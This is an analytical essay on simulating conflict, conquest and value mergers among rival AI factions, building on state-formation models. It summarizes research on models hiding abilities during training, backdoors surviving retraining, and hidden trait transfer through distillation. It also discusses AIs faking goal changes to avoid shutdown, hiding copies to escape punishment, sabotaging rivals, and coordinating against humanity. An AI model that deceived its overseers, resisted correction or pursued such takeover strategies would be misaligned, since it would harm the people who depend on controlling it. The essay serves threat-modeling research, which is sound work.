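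A modeler can also make adoption depend on contact by multiplying the basic rate by the share of factions that already have the technique. With a rate of 0.1 and one initial adopter among 66, half the factions would have it after roughly 42 steps, compared with about 700 under Cederman's rule. Spread starts slowly because few factions have the technique to copy, then accelerates. Techniques that require special chips should stay on the slower hardware clock.

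Faster spread does not necessarily restore peace. Once every state adopts Cederman's innovation, the differences between them disappear, but all of them are permanently left with a lower superiority threshold. Cederman suggests that real defenders would develop countermeasures, which could raise the threshold again, but this version of the model leaves out countermeasures.

An adapted model should spread attack techniques and repairs at different rates. A faction with a 0.001 chance per step of installing a repair stays exposed for 1,000 steps on average, compared with ten steps if the chance is 0.1. Fast repairs would help factions survive even if attack techniques spread just as quickly, as long as each repair blocked the attack completely.

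Fast copying also gives a leader a reason to attack early. Suppose it has a 70% chance of winning today but expects only 50% once its rival has copied its technique. The rival is then the rising side in Fearon's model, because its chance will increase from 30% to 50%. With δ at 0.9 and c at 0.1, the left side of Fearon's condition is 0.15 and the right side is 0.01, so the leader prefers to fight immediately. If the attack takes longer to prepare than the technique takes to spread, the leader will lose its advantage before it can strike.

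## Deciding how much a winner gains from a defeated rival

A leader that strikes in time still has to use what it captures. The conquest yield is the share of a defeated rival's power that the winner can use, from 0 to 1. The rule for taxing provinces in Cederman's model implies a conquest yield, although the model has no explicit number for it.

### The extraction formula

Every square produces 10 units per step. In Cederman's rule, a capital keeps all of its own 10 units and collects from each province the fraction

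f(d) = 0.2 + 0.8/(1 + (d/3)^10)

where d is the province's distance from the capital. The rate is about 99% at a distance of two, 60% at three and 24% at four. From five on it stays close to the floor of 20%.

Suppose that distance counts grid steps and that a state owns every square within a certain number of steps of its capital.

| Reach of the state | Squares | Units produced | Units collected | Share collected |
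|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 61 | 610 | 281 | 46% |
| 10 steps | 221 | 2,210 | 601 | 27% |

The larger state has 3.6 times the land but only 2.1 times the income.

The same formula gives the conquest yield for a war between equals. If a state with a reach of five steps conquers a neighbor of the same size and shape, all 61 new squares lie more than five steps from its capital and bring in about 122 units. The neighbor collected 281 units from them, so the yield is about 0.43. Raising the floor from 0.2 to 0.5 would raise the yield to about 0.75. Cederman warns that too high a floor makes conquest too easy and immediately causes conflict throughout the system.

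Cederman also kept the distance threshold low, at 3, to get a reasonably stable system of many states. The model has no secession, so something else had to limit growth. In a later version, Cederman (2008) represented technological change by shifting the extraction curve during the run. Raising the threshold from 3 to 10 means the state with a reach of ten steps collects about 1,943 units instead of 601.

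A modeler who copies the formula into a simulation of AI factions therefore also copies a value that Cederman picked to keep many actors alive. Distance in squares means little for data centers, so setting the conquest yield, y, directly is better. A winner with power W that defeats a rival with power L then has power W + yL.

### Secession

A conquered province in Cederman's model never rebels. Gavrilets, Anderson and Turchin allow rebellion in *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, where each village passes a fixed share of its resources (10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the run) to the village above it. A polity's power is the resources available to its chief village. Each year, a village directly below the chief village secedes, taking its own subordinates with it, if it expects to repel the chief's attack and is willing to accept the losses from fighting. When a chief dies, a random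 number of villages leave without a war.

Rebellion is easy partly because a chief gets so little from each village. Suppose a chief village has six equal subordinates, each producing 1 unit and paying the chief 20% of it. The chief village also produces 1 unit, so it has 2.2 in total. A village that leaves keeps its whole unit and faces a chief with 2.0. The rebel holds out one time in three if the chances of winning are proportional to power, and one time in five if they are proportional to the square of power.

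If the chief could use everything its villages produced, the rebel would face 6 units instead of 2, and its chances would fall to 1 in 7 or 1 in 37. A high conquest yield therefore also helps a winner keep what it has conquered.

In runs of 1,000 years on maps of 37 to 91 villages, large polities kept forming and collapsing. The ten most significant lasted less than 70 years on average. A single polity sometimes took the whole map, but only when the chances of winning depended on the square of power. This was most likely with the highest tribute and the longest-lived chiefs, and the polity held the map for at most 35% of the run.

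Without secession, no rule in this model would create new polities, so their number could only fall. A polity that took the whole map would keep it until the end of the run. Most runs would probably reach that point if they lasted long enough, because even a weak attacker has some chance of winning and every elimination would be permanent. Leaving secession out of an AI simulation would therefore push it toward hegemony even without any assumptions specific to AI.

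The average time a chief stayed in power (5, 10 or 20 years) explained about a third of the variation in the size of the largest polity and more than half of the variation in how long large polities lasted. An AI faction may escape this dependence on a leader's tenure because model weights do not age. But it would face a similar problem whenever it replaced its central model, since groups that obeyed the old model might not obey the new one. A modeler can give each captured group a small chance of leaving at every such replacement.

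States can also break up without a conquered province or a dying ruler. In *Apparent strength conceals instability in a model for the collapse of historical states* (2013), the factions inside a state repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect, depending on which brings them more at the time. Periods of widespread cooperation alternate with collapse for any number of factions above two.

The simplest way to include secession is to let a fixed share of captured power break away in each step. If a faction captures 10 units of power and loses 2% of its captured total in each step, its captured power levels off at 500 units. At a loss rate of 0.1%, the limit is 10,000 units, which may be more than the whole system contains. The right rate depends on what the faction has captured.

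### Replacing the loser instead of ruling it

Villages can rebel because each one keeps its own people and can live without the chief. Gavrilets and his coauthors point out that they built this independence into the model. A captured data center is different because the winner can delete the loser's instances and run its own copies on the same chips, leaving no defeated instances there to rebel.

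Compute should therefore have a high conquest yield, perhaps 0.8 to begin with. If the winner's model gets more work out of each chip than the loser's did, the simulation should count that gain as part of the winner's productivity, since the yield cannot exceed 1. The main danger to captured compute is that people can cut the power or retake the building.

Compute also loses value if nobody maintains it. If a fifth of the chips fail each year, as in the earlier example, a yield of 0.8 falls to about 0.41 after three years. A modeler can use 0.8 for a conflict that lasts weeks and reduce it over time in longer runs.

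No faction can replace engineers, grid operators, courts and customers by copying a file, at least until AI systems can do all of their work. These people resemble conquered villages more than captured chips do, because they can refuse to work, work badly or help a rival. They may also carry on as before, as a power company might if the new owner pays the electricity bills.

Specialization makes rebellion harder, according to Gavrilets and his coauthors, because a province that depends on the rest of the polity cannot easily survive alone. A chip plant depends on many other firms and could hardly become a rival faction, but it can hurt the winner just by stopping deliveries. A reasonable starting yield for suppliers and institutions is Cederman's floor of 0.2, with a range from 0 to 0.8.

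### Retraining captured weights

Capturing a rival's weights gives the winner a copy, but the loser may have others. A faction could also steal the weights without a war, and then a later conquest adds nothing to this part of the yield. The weights are valuable only for the skills and knowledge that the winner's own models lack.

The winner can retrain the captured model to pursue the winner's goals, an option no conqueror of people has had. If retraining worked reliably, the winner could gain the rival's abilities without any resistance from the rival.

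Several experiments suggest that retraining can overwrite values easily. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models one of two motives for assigning ships to trade routes, either following an egalitarian charter or maximizing profit. A model with the charter motive followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two motives conflicted. That figure was 13% when 2% of the examples in its later training favored profit. The equivalent change to a model with the profit motive reduced its profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%.

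In conversation, the charter model endorsed its charter about as often as before. A winner therefore has to judge whether retraining has worked by watching what the captured model does when its old and new goals conflict, not by asking it what it values.

Other models gave way more slowly. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained an open OpenAI model to follow a written constitution, then rewarded it for answering a certain type of harmful request. Halfway through this second training, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of test requests, compared with 82% for the same model without the constitution. By the end, the two rates were about equal. Some traits survived; for example, lying barely increased. The constitution-trained model still referred to its rules, but before 92% of its harmful answers it reasoned that they did not apply to the request, compared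 with 34% for the other model.

A faction might be able to prepare its models to resist retraining after capture. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI models trained toward traits such as truthfulness and fairness deteriorated less under later harmful training than comparison models did. They still deteriorated, and the researchers have not isolated the cause of the difference. This supports giving some factions' captured models a longer retraining time, but not permanent loyalty.

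A captured model might also resist on purpose. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that hid an ability even during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The resistance quickly failed when the researchers instead trained the models on examples of correct work. They also found that frontier models sometimes reason about holding back when they know enough about their training. The experiment shows that such resistance is possible, but it doesn't show how common it is, because the researchers built these models to resist and the models hid abilities rather than loyalties.

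Hidden behavior is a greater problem for a winner, because a captured model could behave well until a particular signal appears. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether further training removes such a behavior when the trainer does not know what it is. The first round of training erased it in about 56% of 115 experiments, and a second round removed almost all of the rest. When a model had between two and four hidden behaviors, the first round erased only about 36% of them. Traces remained inside the model even after the behavior was gone.

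These results are more encouraging for a winner than those of Hubinger and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that some hidden behaviors survived safety training. But Huang and colleagues used a small model with 8 billion parameters. They also knew what to look for when they checked whether the training had worked, whereas a winner might never find out what it had missed.

Even a successful retraining may not last. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained into a new behavior and then back to their original one keep an imprint of the new behavior and relearn it faster. If the same holds for loyalties, agents of the defeated faction could win back a captured model with less training than the first time. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a theory by Ji and colleagues that models tend to revert toward the behavior they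 learned in pretraining. If so, a captured model might drift away from the winner's goals without returning to the loser's.

Instead of running the captured model, the winner could train its own models on the captured model's outputs. The winner's own values may change as a result, a risk that conquerors of land do not face. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes how a model trained on another's outputs can inherit its preferences and even its misalignment, even after filters have removed every visible reference to them. The effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same original model, so rivals that started from the same open-weight model would be most exposed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that these traits can also pass between different models if the training questions cover a broad range of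 subjects.

Retraining is thus often easy, but making sure that it has worked is hard. A simple rule for the winner is to use a captured model only if

b > qD

where b is the gain in power from using it, q is the chance that a harmful behavior survives, and D is the power the winner would lose if it did. If the model would add 10% to the winner's power and a hidden behavior could destroy half of it, the winner should use the model only if q is below 20%. A winner that already has a good model of its own has little to gain and should usually delete the rival's.

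### Setting the yields

The overall yield is the average of the assets' yields, weighted by each asset's share of the loser's power. In the following example, 70% of that power came from compute, 10% from skills that the winner's models lack, and 20% from people who worked for the loser or bought from it.

| Captured asset | Share of the loser's power | Starting yield | Range to test | What lowers the yield |
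|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 70% | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1 | Damage, power cuts, lack of maintenance |
| Weights | 10% | 0.5 | 0 to 0.9 | Failed retraining, hidden behavior |
| Suppliers and institutions | 20% | 0.2 | 0 to 0.8 | Refusal, slow work, help for rivals |

The overall yield is 0.65, above the 0.43 that Cederman's formula gives for a war between equals. If suppliers stop maintaining the captured chips, the yield falls to about 0.38 within three years. The starting yields are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for a conflict between AI factions. The evidence does support keeping them separate, because weights and people can resist in ways that chips cannot.

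The rate of secession should differ too. Retrained models and human institutions need an extra rate, but the winner's own copies on captured chips don't, because they can break away like any other block of its instances.

### Destruction before capture

Fighting can destroy some of what the winner hoped to take. Gavrilets and his coauthors make every participant in a war lose a share of its resources equal to δ times the chance that the winner would have lost. The modeler chooses δ, up to 1. If δ is 0.5, both sides lose 5% of their resources when the winner had a 90% chance of success, and 20% when it had a 60% chance. Resources then grow back slowly in peacetime.

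Under this rule, one-sided wars destroy little. That is plausible for damage from combat but not for sabotage, because a faction that is certain to lose has the strongest reason to wreck its hardware before the enemy arrives. An adapted model needs a separate term:

usable yield = y × (1 − c) × (1 − s)

The share of the loser's assets that the fighting destroys is c, and the share of the remainder that the loser deliberately destroys is s. When y is 0.65 and c is 5%, the usable yield is 0.62 without sabotage and 0.19 if the loser destroys 70% of what is left.

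Sabotage takes time and access. A faction can delete files within seconds, but wrecking thousands of chips may require people on site, and they may refuse to destroy property worth billions. The modeler can set s to zero when an attack is a complete surprise and increase it with the length of the warning. An attacker that wants the hardware then has another reason to strike without warning.

The threat of sabotage can also deter an attack, but not under Cederman's rules, where states compare only force and attack a weak neighbor however little they would gain. In the model by Gavrilets and his coauthors, higher expected losses and exhaustion from recent wars both make an attack less likely. A modeler can also make the chance of attack depend on the usable yield. This should not apply to preventive attacks, since a faction that fears a rival's growth may attack even if nothing usable would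 survive.

An attacker may even prefer destroying a rival's resources to capturing them. Beren Millidge thinks a cyberattack would be the fastest way for a leading AI to cripple its competitors. It could shut down their compute and delete their weights, or introduce small errors that make their models worse without anyone noticing. The yield is then zero, but the rival is gone or weaker. A zero yield can also affect later wars, since a faction with 50 units that captures 16 from one rival can expect to attack another that has 30, which it could not do if it had captured nothing.

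The modeler also has to decide what happens when an attacker reaches the center of a faction. In the villages model, the attacker works its way up the hierarchy. It gets the whole polity if it conquers the chief village, but keeps only the branch it has taken if the defender stops it earlier. In Cederman's model, the fall of a capital breaks up the state, but the attacker gains just one square.

If an AI faction controls its data centers through a central permission system, an attacker that captures the system intact may get every connected data center. If the loser destroys the system first, control of each data center may pass to whoever operates it locally, and the winner has to take them one by one.

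### Whether size has its own costs

Designers of strategy games also have to keep each conquest from making the next one easier. Millidge notes that games like *Civilization* penalize players for expanding too much by raising maintenance costs, slowing science and making unhappy citizens riot. He considers these penalties artificial, because large historical empires tended to do better than small ones in areas such as science and wealth. He thinks they stand in for things such games cannot simulate, like officials and nobles who harm the empire by pursuing their own interests.

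Millidge expects large AI factions to avoid most of these internal problems because, as Dai also argued, parts with the same goals need little policing. The parts could also exchange their internal states directly, at up to terabytes per second, while people exchange about one word per second. An AI faction could therefore keep growing quickly at sizes where human organizations slow down.

This argument is stronger for a faction that grows by copying itself than for one that grows by conquest. Even identical copies can coordinate badly, as the experiments with teams of agents showed. A conqueror also takes on unfamiliar hardware, software with unknown flaws, staff who worked for the enemy and perhaps retrained models of doubtful loyalty. If the winner uses a tenth of the captured compute to monitor the rest, a yield of 0.8 becomes 0.72.

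If the winner replaces the loser's instances with its own copies, the captured machines become vulnerable to the same failures as the rest of the faction. A faction made up of copies faces fewer small losses than an empire of different peoples, which may lose one province at a time, but it is in greater danger of losing everything at once.

A modeler can represent the ordinary disadvantages of size by raising a faction's total strength to the power of a before comparing it with a rival's. If a is 1, size has no disadvantage. At lower values, a leader needs a bigger advantage in total strength to pass the superiority threshold of 2.2.

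| Value of a | Gain in usable strength from doubling in size | Advantage in total strength needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 87% | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 3.7 |

The value of 0.6 is close to what Cederman's extraction formula implies for a state that grows from 61 to 221 squares. The value of 1 corresponds to a faction that suffers no disadvantage from its size, and Millidge's view suggests a value close to that. The modeler should apply a to the total strength that remains after the conquest yield and leave distance out of the calculation, because including it would count the same loss twice.

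Millidge thinks that by the 17th and 18th centuries, European states could run huge empires with few revolts, and that coalitions of rivals had become the main limit on their growth. Coalitions would also be the main limit on an AI faction with a high conquest yield and few drawbacks from size, but its rivals might have only one war in which to combine against it.

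## Adding mergers in which rivals combine their values

Rivals that combine against a leader usually form a coalition, whose members keep their own forces and goals and can leave once the danger has passed. They could also agree to a value merger, in which they replace themselves with one agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. Cederman's model has no rule for value mergers.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared trading and merging as ways for two companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and forgo some deals because each lacks information the other has. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own interests. Dai argued that AIs could avoid those as well. Two AIs would build a third that maximizes a weighted average of what each of them wants, and would hand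 over all their information and physical assets to it. They would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI has the agreed goal. Dai thought that any society of AIs might merge in this way until one agent was left, which in a simulation would be hegemony without conquest.

### Rivalry as a protection for people

Some people hope that competing AIs would limit one another's power, or would at least need laws. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live securely among far more capable machines if the machines kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace. If so, preserving today's legal institutions would do little to protect people.

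A forum discussion of Hanson's *Why not wait on AI risk?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as claiming that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity. One reason he gives is that people cannot reason reliably about the code of such systems. Hanson finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would merge to defeat the checks that competition provides.

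Dai also argues that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that does not, because the two could not agree on whether their successor should obey a shutdown order. Dai worries that this would put safe AIs at a disadvantage. In a simulation, it means that a faction under its owner's control can merge only if the owner agrees.

### The bargaining range

Suppose faction A would win a war against faction B with probability 0.6. The war would destroy 20% of everything the two own, and the winner would take the rest. A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original total from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68. This range is 0.20 wide, which is the share that war would destroy. If they split that saving equally, A would get 0.58.

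The conquest yield affects the width of the range. In the next example, A has 60% of the power, B has 40%, and each side's chance of winning equals its share. The winner keeps its own power and adds the usable part of the loser's.

| Conquest yield | Lowest share A would accept | Highest share B would let A have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 52% | 68% |
| 0.19 | 41% | 79% |

The lower values are the yields from the earlier example, with and without sabotage. At a yield of 1, war wastes nothing, so a deal would not avoid any losses. Factions that can wreck their hardware before an enemy captures it have more to gain from a deal.

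Both sides also have to hold similar views of the odds. In the war that destroys 20%, suppose A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 50% chance. A then demands at least 0.64 and B at least 0.40, which add up to 1.04, more than the total available. No deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 125%.

Even when the range is wide, A and B may fail to agree on a number, because A wants 0.68 and B wants to hold A to 0.48. Stefan Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, considers catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems a risk to humanity's survival, even if each system does what its developers want. He thinks developers are better placed to prevent it than the more far-sighted AIs that come later. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents built on current language models negotiated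 and carried out their own contracts, but they performed poorly when the parties' situations were unequal, as those of rival factions usually would be.

An agreement also has to hold after the parties have made it. Suppose A and B avoid the destruction of a war by holding a lottery that A wins 60% of the time. If B wins the draw, A can still attack, again with a 60% chance of victory. If A always does this, B loses everything 84% of the time overall instead of 60%. A value merger would solve this problem because neither of the original factions would have any forces left after the handover.

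### Turning the bargain into a goal

A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the number is higher the more an agent wants that outcome. The usual proposal for a merged goal is a weighted sum of the two factions' utilities:

U = w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B

The weights w_A and w_B add up to 1. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi justifies using a weighted sum. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) states it for an agent that serves several parties with the same beliefs about what each course of action would lead to. For such an agent, a policy that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the parties' values is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. This is a weak requirement, because a successor that served A alone would also meet it, as Critch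 points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), but B would never agree to build one.

A weighted sum can produce the same one-sided result by accident. Suppose each faction's utility equals the share of resources devoted to its goal, and the weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Each unit moved from B's goal to A's adds 0.6 to the sum and subtracts 0.4, so the successor devotes everything to A's goal. B gets nothing, though it could have expected 0.32 from war. Equal weights do not help, because every division then gives the same total.

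The factions can instead write a fixed split into the agreement, such as 58% of resources for A's goal, or hold a lottery in which A's goal has a 58% chance of getting everything. With utilities like these, the split and the lottery are worth the same to each side.

In other cases, rivals will agree to merge only if a lottery decides whose goal the successor pursues. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. Neither values anything less, so an even split satisfies neither. A successor that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal had a slightly better chance of success, so the AI with the harder goal would refuse to join. A coin toss would give each AI close to a 50% chance of getting what it wants. But standard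 decision theory never ranks a coin toss above both of its possible results, so two rational AIs might agree only on a successor that is irrational by that standard. They could avoid this by tossing the coin before they build the successor, provided the loser cannot back out.

Weighted sums work better when each extra unit of resources matters less than the one before. If utility is the square root of a goal's share of resources, the best share for A is

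w_A² / (w_A² + w_B²)

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A's goal gets 0.36/0.52, or about 69%. That is slightly above the 68% limit in the earlier example, but factions with square-root utilities are risk-averse, so they would accept worse deals to avoid war. Facing the same war, A would accept as little as 29%, and B would let A have as much as 87%.

The result also depends on the units the factions use to report their utilities. If B reported the same preferences with every number doubled and the weights stayed at 0.6 and 0.4, A's share would fall from 69% to 36%. Critch notes that parties may exaggerate how much the successor's decisions affect them, or how well they would do without a deal, and leaves the problem of honest reporting to later work. A simulation can avoid this difficulty by recording the agreed split of resources directly.

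### When the factions disagree about the world

Harsanyi's formula assumes that both parties assign the same probabilities to events. Critch asked what a jointly owned machine should do when they don't. He proved that a Pareto optimal machine must judge each party's gains by that party's own beliefs. It must also shift weight over time toward the party that better predicts what the machine observes. A's new weight is

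w_A × p_A / (w_A × p_A + w_B × p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the two parties had given to what the machine then observed. Suppose the weights start out equal, A had given the event a probability of 0.8, and B had given it 0.4. A's weight becomes 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds.

The rule works like a bet that both sides want to make. Each trusts its own forecast, so before the event each expects its weight to rise from 0.5 to about 0.58 on average.

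Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each would then expect 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No robot with fixed weights would carry out this arrangement. But the gain exists only in their beliefs, and if the cake actually looks red half the time, each gets 15 on average.

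Averaging the parties' beliefs can be worse still. Dai describes two AIs that find a locked safe and are each 90% sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and the money needed for one attempt is worth 2. Alone, each would value an attempt at 2.7 and make it. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, value an attempt at 1.35 and leave the safe shut. Knowing this, the AIs would refuse to merge. Critch's rule avoids this problem by using the proposing AI's beliefs to value each attempt.

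In a long simulation, shifting weights can make an equal merger one-sided. With square-root utilities and equal weights, each goal starts with half the resources. After one event like the one above, A's goal gets 80%, and after two it gets 94%.

Critch assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and has already taken them into account. Factions with secret information would not meet this condition. If Bob had seen evidence that Alice had not, she should want to buy it from him instead of betting against him. A modeler could keep the split fixed by default and let the weights shift in separate runs.

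### Objections to value mergers

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) objects that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine, in which case the idea of merging them is not much better than the idea of merging people's. Today's language models have no separate file that lists their goals.

Defenders of the proposal reply that the factions don't need a formula. They could isolate the parts of their networks that rank outcomes and train a successor on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If they couldn't, they could negotiate a written compromise and train a new model to follow it. This is closer to what developers can do now, but it may not give the successor the intended goal. As with a retrained captive model, the factions would have to test the successor's behavior as well as ask it what it values.

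Another reply is that AIs whose goals are easy to read could merge and would outcompete those that could not, so mergers would become common even if most AIs were unsuited to them at first. This assumes that merging brings a large advantage, which the critics also dispute.

Another objection is that AIs can escape punishment more easily than people, because an AI can hide copies of itself on machines anywhere, while a person has only one body for the police to find. A merger reduces the need for punishment because the partners hand over everything that would make a betrayal worthwhile. A faction that secretly kept a copy of its old weights would have no compute to run it on, at least until it could steal or rent some. The partners should therefore worry more about undeclared data centers than about undeclared files. Large data centers are hard to hide, but cloud accounts and stolen passwords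 to the successor's machines are easier to hide.

The most serious difficulty is probably checking the successor. The 2023 post compares reading another AI's code to coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Dai answers that the partners would not have to interpret an existing mind, since they would build the new one together and watch every step. This is a good answer for a system whose programmers wrote its goal as readable code. But a neural network acquires its goals through training, so the partners could agree on every line of the training program and still not know exactly what the network had learned.

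One partner might also plant a hidden behavior in the training data. The other could respond with further training, which usually removed such behaviors in Huang and colleagues' experiments. But further training might also change the agreed compromise, and a partner might propose it for that purpose.

The factions could also rewrite their own goals instead of building a successor. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI might do this to win the trust of others. An AI that wants only paperclips might get more of them by coming to care about its programmers too, because they would then not switch it off. A promise would not be enough, since the programmers would expect the AI to break it once it no longer feared them. Changing its goals helps the AI only if others can at least partly observe them, and this gives it a reason to fake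 the change. In the story that opens the paper, the AI searches itself for a hidden mechanism that might restore its old goal.

Dai suggested that a trusted third party could verify and enforce such changes. Two large groups might then remain unmerged at the end, because no outsider would be left to check them.

The modeler can represent all these worries with one number, f, the chance each partner assigns to the successor secretly serving the other. In the earlier example, where war destroys 20%, suppose the partners agree on 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B. If a rigged successor would leave the victim with nothing, A prefers the merger to war only when f is below 17%, and B only when it is below 24%. If war is unlikely and each side could keep what it has, they will tolerate much less risk.

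### Merging files and merging goals

Developers already merge AI models, but they do it by combining the weights. The simplest method is to average two weight files of the same size, number by number. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) review the research and report that merging has become a mainstream part of model development. A merged model can have the skills of several specialized ones and costs no more to run than any one of them. Some merged models have reached top positions on public leaderboards.

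The method works best when all the models descend from the same pretrained model. Later training usually changes the weights only slightly, so the models stay close together and averaging their weights still produces a working model. Song and Zheng give an upper limit on the extra error from averaging two such models, which grows with the square of the distance between their weights.

Simply averaging the weights of two independently trained models usually fails badly, even if both models are good. The order of units within a layer of a neural network is arbitrary, so shuffling them doesn't change what the network does, as long as their connections move with them. A network with only two layers of ten units has about 13 trillion equivalent arrangements. Averaging two networks with different arrangements mixes unrelated weights.

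Researchers can partly fix this by matching units that do similar jobs before averaging them. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) addresses the harder case of models that differ in kind. The theory of why merging works is also incomplete for current training methods. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) notes that it has mostly covered models trained on examples of good answers, with little attention to those trained by reinforcement learning.

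None of this amounts to a value merger. Averaging two models' weights equally does not produce an agent that gives each side's goal half the resources. Developers choose a merging method by how well the merged model performs its tasks, while factions would need to know how it acts when their goals conflict. Song and Zheng cover work on merging models tuned to different human preferences, which comes closer, but those models normally need a common ancestor, and rival factions' models would often lack one.

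Two agents that share a file can also have different goals, as the clashes between identical Claude instances showed. Factions could merge their values without combining any files, by training a new model from scratch and deleting both old ones. They would still have to transfer their data centers, passwords, contracts and staff. A modeler should therefore not use the success rate of weight merging as the success rate of value mergers.

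### Mergers under threat

Research on states offers some evidence about when rivals would want to merge. McDonald and Galambos (2024), in *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation*, simulate three political units, called here the protector, the joiner and the outsider. The protector may offer to defend the joiner if it gives up its independence. If the joiner accepts, the two become one state. The outsider then decides whether to attack the new state or, if the joiner refused, the joiner alone. Whoever wins a war rules all the units that fought in it.

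In return for protection, the joiner lets the protector set the new state's aims and accepts heavier taxes than the protector pays. The joiner gets a share of a larger army, but this is worth less to it if the two differ in ideology, which the model measures on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.3 reduces the army's value to the joiner by 30%.

McDonald and Galambos created 70,875 international systems with different mixes of ideology, population, taxation and war costs, and played the game 100 times in each.

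| Outcome | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Merger for economic gain, with no threat | 1.7% |
| Merger that deters an attack | 4.3% |
| Merger followed by war | 4.6% |
| War without a merger | 28.2% |
| Neither merger nor war | 61.2% |

Mergers that deterred an attack were about 2.5 times as common as mergers for economic gain. McDonald and Galambos also count the mergers followed by war as war-induced, which raises the ratio to about five. But in roughly a third of the mergers followed by war, if the joiner had stayed independent, the outsider would not have attacked it. Without these cases, the ratio is a little over four.

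The danger of provoking an attack also prevented mergers. In 7.8% of all games, the joiner stayed independent because the outsider would have attacked a merged state. The joiner remained a buffer between the other two, and the outsider attacked nobody. In another 1.4%, the protector made no offer because of the same danger.

Units that could defend themselves had less need to merge. When average spending on defense rose from 5% to 35% of resources, mergers that McDonald and Galambos count as war-induced fell from 13.7% of games to 5.3%. Higher war costs also made war-induced mergers rarer, while economic mergers rose from 1.1% to 2.5%.

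These percentages describe randomly generated states and should not go into a model of AI factions. The general pattern is more useful because AI factions would face the same comparison, in which giving up independence is more attractive to a weak actor that expects to lose it anyway. In the study, a state that joins another loses all say over the new state's aims, whereas a partner in a value merger keeps a share, which should make merging more attractive to AI factions. But the study's states cannot form ordinary alliances. AI factions that could would often choose an alliance over a merger, because it is quicker and they can leave it.

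### A merger rule

A merger is possible if it leaves enough for both partners to do better than they would alone:

(1 − f) × M > V_A + V_B

M is the power of the merged faction, f is the chance each partner assigns to the successor being rigged, and V_A and V_B are the power that A and B each expect to keep if they do not merge.

Suppose A has 28 units of power, B has 20, and a third faction, C, has 50. C is 2.5 times as strong as B, so it will probably attack B. If it wins with a conquest yield of 0.65, it will have 63 units, 2.25 times as many as A, and A will be in danger too. Suppose also that, without a merger, B has a 10% chance of keeping its power and A has a 50% chance. They can then expect to keep 2 and 14 units, or 16 in total. If merging loses a tenth of their power, the merged faction has 43.2 units, which the partners value at 41 after a 5% discount for fear of fraud. This is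 more than 16, so they merge. C is now only 1.16 times as strong as the merged faction and is unlikely to attack. A's share can be anywhere from 34% to 95%, because B expects to keep only 2 units alone and would accept as little as 5% of the merged faction.

Without C, A and B would keep 28 and 20 units by staying apart. That is more than 41, so they would not merge.

After the merger, two factions of 43.2 and 50 units remain, and neither is likely to attack the other. A rule based only on threats would produce no further mergers, leaving a balance of power. Dai's argument for a single agent relies on the gains from cooperation continuing after the threats have gone. Suppose each faction uses 15% of its power to guard against the other, which it would no longer need to do after merging. Apart, the two have 79.2 units left for their goals. Merging would again lose a tenth of their combined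 power, leaving 83.9. If they discount this by 5% for fear of fraud, it is worth 79.7 to them and they merge, but at 6% it is worth only 78.8 and they stay apart. Small differences in numbers that nobody has measured can therefore determine whether such a simulation ends with one agent or two.

| Setting | Starting value | Range to test |
|---|---|---|
| Power lost in merging | 10% | 0 to 30% |
| Fear of a rigged successor (f) | 5% | 0 to 25% |
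| Saving from no longer guarding against the partner | 15% | 0 to 40% |
| Time to build the successor | 4 months | 1 week to 6 months |

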